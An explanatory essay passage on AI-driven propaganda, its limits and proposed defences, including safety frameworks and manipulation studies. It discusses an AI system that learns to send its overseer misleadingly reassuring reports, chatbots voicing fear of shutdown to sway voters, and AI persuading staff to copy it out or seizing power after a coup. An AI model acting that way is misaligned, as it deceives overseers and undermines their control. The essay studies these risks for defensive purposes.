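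Politicians can already benefit from this kind of doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about a politician's scandal and then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but did not seem to when it was a video.

These experiments predate the spread of realistic AI video, so video may have lost some of that power since. If it has, people would again judge a report mainly by who made it, as they did before cameras. Societies managed to fight epidemics and hold elections under those conditions. The danger is greater where people have no source they all trust, because then nobody's word could settle whether a video is real.

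### From persuasive tools to powerful AI systems

People give the orders in all these cases, but two essays from before ChatGPT consider whether persuasive AI could also lead to a loss of human control. Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* lists several kinds of tool, including some that analyse an audience, choose what appears in its news feed or talk to it directly. A "coach" would listen to a conversation and tell the user what to say next. More speculatively, someone who stole a copy of an AI system could experiment on it endlessly and might find inputs that make the system switch sides.

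Kokotajlo expects movements to use such tools on outsiders, and also on their own members to keep them faithful. The best-funded movements would have the most data and the best tools, so the world might end up with fewer, stronger and more rigid ideologies. That could help AI systems take over even if they had no part in the propaganda. Kokotajlo thinks the crucial moment is the last one at which people can still prevent a takeover, and a society that argues badly may fail to act by then.

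In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) proposed three benchmarks for how persuasive AI would have to be to pose such risks. In the most demanding, people know the AI may be lying to them, but after talking to it for as long as they like, half of them trust it over all other sources for at least the next few days. The other two are a companion with as much influence on its user's opinions as a charismatic partner, and an assistant that people trust enough to let it filter their news. Barnes gave the first a 15 per cent chance, and each of the others 30 per cent, of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called these numbers "very made-up".

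Barnes expected that training AI to persuade people would be easy, because developers can measure success within minutes. A budget of $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people earning $20 an hour, more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. AI's success against expert persuaders fits Barnes's expectation. But changing someone's view of a policy is a much smaller effect than becoming the source they trust most, and no published experiment has shown an AI becoming that source for half of its users.

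Barnes judged the threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, though the two overlap. An AI system able to plan for years could also hack, earn money and design technology, so persuasion would be one of its tools.

### What would have to change?

Three things would have to change before the treaty campaign became a step toward loss of control. The official would have to let the system choose audiences and messages and spend the budget without anyone checking. The system would need an aim the official didn't share. And it would have to influence people who control something it needs, such as its funding, its access to computers or the rules that limit it.

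The official is one of those people. If the campaign continues whenever the weekly report looks good, the system may learn to write reassuring reports instead of persuading foreign voters. Training on approval would be enough to cause this without a hidden plan, much as it led the models in Williams and Carroll's experiment to manipulate the users who were easiest to manipulate. A misleading report is far from a takeover, but the system would now be influencing the official's decisions by misleading him.

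Companies could take the next step for commercial reasons. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, an AI company facing regulation has its companion chatbots tell users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down. The company is still in charge and wants to protect its profits, but it would create a large group of voters who oppose shutting AI systems down. Those voters would also benefit an AI system with aims of its own.

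A coup could lead to loss of control more directly. A contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with enormous power. They couldn't easily have other people supervise it, because those people might oppose the coup. If the AI system had its own aims, it would then be well placed to take power. Propaganda that helped the plotters would also have helped remove the people who could have stopped the AI system.

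### Limits that no intelligence removes

Sceptics can answer that even clever persuaders face limits, and Barnes, though worried, gives several reasons to think so. Our ancestors could gain a lot by manipulating each other, and people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly, so evolution has probably left few simple tricks that work on everyone. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for ways to control minds, with little success. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the campaign spending.

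There is also a mathematical limit, which the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). It applies to a listener who reasons perfectly and knows how the persuader decides what to say. Some messages can make such a listener more confident of a claim, but others must then make them less confident, and the changes cancel out:

*belief before the message = average belief after it, over all the messages the persuader might send*

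Suppose a perfectly rational citizen thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the defence treaty makes war more likely, and will oppose it only if that rises to 50 per cent. The official can raise the citizen's estimate to 50 per cent in at most 40 per cent of cases, and a more intelligent persuader can do no better. The citizen's estimates must still average 20 per cent, so the estimate has to fall to zero in the other cases (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20).

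Real people are easier to persuade than a perfect reasoner because they don't discount an AI's arguments as fully. In the contest with debaters, they tended to move toward whatever the AI argued for. Barnes adds that an AI system doesn't have to convince anyone permanently if people trust it and come back for more advice before the effect wears off, as they might with an assistant they use every day.

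The limits also apply less to an AI system that needs to persuade only a few people than to one that has to win over a country. Suppose that one person in a hundred would do what a very persuasive AI asked, and that any one of 300 employees could copy it to an outside computer. The chance that at least one would agree is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the employees worked in 150 fixed pairs and both members of a pair had to approve the copying, the chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent, even though the AI would be just as persuasive.

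## What limits AI propaganda, and how well do the defences work?

Defenders can try to stop people from making AI propaganda, keep it from spreading, or help the public resist it. No known defence stops a determined government, but several make a campaign more expensive or less effective. Researchers have tested the third approach, which acts on people's beliefs, far more thoroughly than the other two.

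### Refusals and bans

Models are inconsistent about refusing to write propaganda, and an operator needs only one that complies. *When Agents Persuade* tested several models, all now old, by asking them for propaganda articles. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. GPT-4o, Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1 complied, and a classifier labelled 99, 99 and 77 per cent of their articles, respectively, as propaganda. GPT-4o's figure was still 99 per cent when it was told beforehand not to produce propaganda.

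Retraining worked much better. The researchers gave Llama pairs of articles on the same subject, one propagandistic and one neutral, and trained it to prefer the neutral one. With the best of three training methods, the share of propaganda fell from 77 to 10 per cent. Manipulative techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, fell from an average of 24.1 per article to 1.8.

However, the classifier mainly detects a heated style, so a calm article full of true facts that all favour one side might pass. That kind of argument did well in the persuasion experiments. Anyone who downloads Llama can also use the original version instead of the retrained one.

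Companies can also ban propagandists, but a banned operator can switch to another model. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. If an operator runs a model on its own computer, no company can refuse its requests, ban it or monitor it. Olejnik, whose small local models never refused, notes that by 2025 well-funded groups could also download models with hundreds of billions of parameters. He concludes that defenders should concentrate on finding campaigns, because restricting access to models won't be enough.

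### Looking for coordination

A single AI-written post may look just like a person's, but a thousand accounts run by one operator may be detectable because they act together. They might share the same links within minutes of each other or all go quiet at the same time. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to watch continuously for coordination that would be very unlikely among independent people. This approach can catch propaganda even when its claims are true, because it doesn't require anyone to judge them.

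Real people coordinate as well. Members of a church may all post about the same bill on the same evening, and an operator can train a swarm to imitate that pattern. Mistakes are a serious problem because real accounts greatly outnumber fake ones:

*share of flagged accounts that are fake = fake accounts flagged ÷ all accounts flagged*

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the swarm and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real accounts would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 99,900 real ones. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts would be fake. To raise that to 90 per cent, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real account in 10,000. A weaker detector can still help investigators decide where to look, but the platform shouldn't ban people based on its flags alone.

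Olejnik suggests that too much consistency may be another sign of an AI persona. Across 180 topics, his typical persona's score for sticking to its assigned ideology varied by only about 6 per cent around its average. He proposes that investigators ask a suspicious account the same question in several ways, or check whether it remembers details of its supposed life.

The idea is reasonable, but Olejnik did not test whether it could detect AI personas or compare his personas with real people. A committed human partisan may be just as predictable. Olejnik also cites a study by Kovač and others in which most models expressed less stable values than people do, which is evidence against the idea. An operator could also tell a persona to change its mind now and then.

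### Proving that an account or a file is genuine

Platforms could also require proof that a person is behind each account. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that fingerprint and face checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also note that dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if anyone can connect their posts to their names.

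One compromise is to verify people but let them post anonymously. An outside organisation would check each person once and issue a cryptographic token. The platform could confirm that the token was valid and unused without learning whose it was. In a dictatorship, though, the organisation doing the checks would probably be the government that dissidents are hiding from.

Schroeder and colleagues also mention small subscription fees. At $1 a month, a swarm of 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year. That might stop a student, but it is only 2 per cent of the $600,000 annual budget in one of the Rybar network's proposals. Neither fees nor identity checks would stop an operator from paying real people with large followings, as Storm-1516 does.

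The C2PA standard, which OpenAI helps to develop, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. If someone later alters the file, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and most genuine files never had one, so a missing record proves little. The system is therefore better at helping honest people show that a recording is real than at exposing fakes. That could still be valuable in a crisis, when a minister needs the other side to believe a denial.

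### Labels and advance warnings

Warning labels from fact-checkers work fairly well. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reports 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and willingness to share them by 24.7 per cent. Among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent. However, fact-checkers have to check a claim before most people see it, and their labels don't help against propaganda that is true but one-sided.

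A label that only identifies a message as AI-written does much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI. Such labels may help people judge whether a video shows a real event, but they do little to make an argument less persuasive.

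Warnings can also come before the propaganda, an approach called prebunking. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) reports on a trial of short YouTube advertisements that explained tricks such as false choices and emotional language. Viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the tricks when tested within a day. The gain is small, and people who recognise a trick may still be persuaded by it. But the videos can reach millions of people cheaply, and nobody has to predict the next false story to make them.

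The protection fades as people forget what they learned. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) found that reminders make it last longer. A government that expected propaganda against its defence treaty would therefore have to repeat its warnings.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later. More than a quarter of the believers no longer leaned toward the theory. A professional fact-checker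 examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

The effect lasted unusually long. In the experiments on political opinions, about a third to 57 per cent of AI's effect remained after roughly a month. The belief may have stayed weaker because someone who learns that a particular piece of evidence is wrong has no new argument for believing it again, though in real life friends and websites might supply one.

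The main weakness of chatbot corrections, as of propaganda, is that they reach few people. Study participants were paid to talk to the chatbots, and hardly anyone who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement for a political chatbot talked to it. Corrections would reach far more people through the general-purpose chatbots they already use, provided that those chatbots are accurate and their owners want them to be.

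### The AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues combine many of these defences into a larger plan centred on an AI Influence Observatory. This network of universities, charities and international bodies would collect evidence of campaigns in a standard form. Platforms would share limited data with it, approved researchers could study that data in a protected system, and journalists and whistleblowers would contribute what they knew. An impartial body could investigate serious cases that cross borders. Regulators could use the published findings as grounds for penalties or sanctions.

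In the case of the Talarico videos, evidence shared through such a network might have helped platforms recognise the accounts that had spread Storm-1516's earlier stories. But the videos spread within a day, so a careful report weeks later would mostly have helped to punish the operators. The shared data could also expose ordinary users' political activity if a government or a careless researcher got hold of it, so Schroeder and colleagues want to limit what platforms share.

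Another proposed defence is an optional "AI shield" that would label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. It could run on the user's device, so no central database would need to record what the user reads. However, if the shield learned from users' reports, a swarm could mark its own posts as genuine and report its opponents as bots.

The riskiest proposal is to have defensive AI agents reply to a propaganda campaign. Every reply would carry a visible label and a watermark, and an independent body would oversee the agents. Without such rules, a government could use the agents to drown out its critics. Even well-intentioned replies could bury what real people are saying if there were too many, so Schroeder and colleagues would use the agents only against verified manipulation.

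Platforms may have little reason to cooperate, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose that platforms stop paying for swarm content, discount fake engagement when ranking posts and publish audited figures on bot traffic. App stores and advertisers could drop platforms that refuse. Nobody has tested the whole plan, and politicians who benefit from manipulation may block rules that would enforce it, or write them to punish platforms they dislike.

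### How developers and regulators rank the danger

AI companies and regulators disagree about whether manipulation belongs with the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons.

| Document | Does it cover manipulation? | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|
| Google's safety framework, version 3.1 | Yes, since September 2025 | One, marked exploratory |
| OpenAI's main safety framework | Not since April 2025 | None |
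| OpenAI's framework for legal compliance | Yes, since May 2026 | None yet |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Companies set their own |

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added its threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must come through people's interactions with the model, and it must plausibly lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model, Google would need a documented case that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

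Google describes the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends protecting a model that reaches the threshold from theft about as strictly as one that could help with major cyberattacks. It sees no need for stricter protection, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and partly because society can defend itself. The second reason depends on defences like those above, most of which nobody has tested against a large AI campaign.

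The wording about interactions is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a chatbot that argues with voters, but it may not cover a model that writes a thousand posts about the treaty for the official to distribute, since the readers never interact with the model.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, though none for manipulation. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the earlier warnings these would give but criticised Google for making few commitments to outside review.

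OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in April 2025, after its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Persuasion had originally been one of four capabilities it tracked, alongside hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomy. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

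OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research.

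Lack of severity is a weak reason to exclude persuasion, since hate radio caused about 50,000 deaths in Rwanda by Yanagizawa-Drott's speculative estimate. Lack of novelty is a better reason, because radio did this without AI. But OpenAI also counts a harm as new if AI lets a weaker group cause it or makes it less expensive to cause, which is mainly what AI does for propaganda. The strongest reason is that most persuasion fades and opponents can answer it, but this doesn't hold if propaganda helps start a war or helps a ruler abolish elections permanently.

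In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework explicitly covers influence operations and election interference. It sets out three levels of risk for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still at an early stage and that monitoring how people use a model may work better than testing it before release. Monitoring exposed the operations described in OpenAI's threat reports, but companies can't monitor what people do with downloaded models.

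Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before releasing the model. Companies set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

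The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, those with the most advanced models. That makes sense for dangers that only such models pose, but less sense for propaganda, which a small model on a home computer can already write.

### What DeepMind's study measured

DeepMind's research suggests that manipulation is hard to test for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read cards with one-sided arguments. The model had the same kind of hidden goal in both chat conditions, but the researchers told it to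 use manipulative tactics in one and not to deceive anyone in the other.

An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. Both did better than the cards, and both got more people to agree to sign a petition, but neither got more people to give up part of their bonus for a related cause.

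Counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to estimate how much influence a model has. Appeals to fear or guilt were linked to less success, while maligning other groups was linked to more changes of belief. These are only correlations, and the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting.

The AI did best on investments and worst on health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that passes a test on Americans may behave differently elsewhere.

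These results don't show how far the AI moved people compared with no message at all, because even the control group read one-sided material. Akbulut and colleagues also did not study AI as a tool for writing propaganda that others spread. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind plans to study sound, video and AI agents next.

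### Do the same tools help honest people?

AI seems to help honest and dishonest persuaders about equally in conversation. Costello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards increased belief in the theory as effectively as it reduced it, and the standard version did almost as well. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

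Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A company that enforced accuracy in its chatbot would therefore help honest users more than dishonest ones. Propagandists who run their own models wouldn't impose that limit, and it would do little to stop propaganda that relies on true facts.

Honest people may be at a bigger disadvantage in getting attention. Schroeder and colleagues argue that social networks reward outrage and fear, and that people with scruples won't impersonate others or fake a crowd. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure the disadvantage. Honest campaigners also have some advantages, since they can use their real names, appear on television and work with trusted organisations without fear of exposure.

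### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

If both sides of a dispute use AI, the effect on average opinion depends on the difference between them:

*net change = (reach × effect) for one side − (reach × effect) for the other*

Equal access to AI doesn't give both sides an equal audience. Suppose the official's messages reach 40 per cent of the neighbouring country and move those people 2 points against the treaty, while the treaty's supporters reach only 10 per cent but move them 3 points in its favour. Average opinion still shifts 0.5 points against the treaty (0.8 − 0.3), even though the supporters have the more persuasive arguments.

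The timing of opposing messages also matters. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that opposing messages tended to neutralise each other when people received them together, but when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one. An official who releases a false story the night before a vote may face no opposing message before people vote.

Competing campaigns also don't cancel out each other's mobilisation. If one brings 1 per cent of the country onto the streets against the treaty and its rival brings out another 1 per cent in favour, average opinion may not change, but twice as many people are protesting and the two crowds may fight.

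Competition offers the least protection where a ruler can silence the other side. The Nazis gained votes from radio in March 1933 after taking their opponents off the air. A dictator who controls the chatbots, the platforms and the identity checks could do the same with AI. He could also use the tools meant to detect fake accounts to identify critics.
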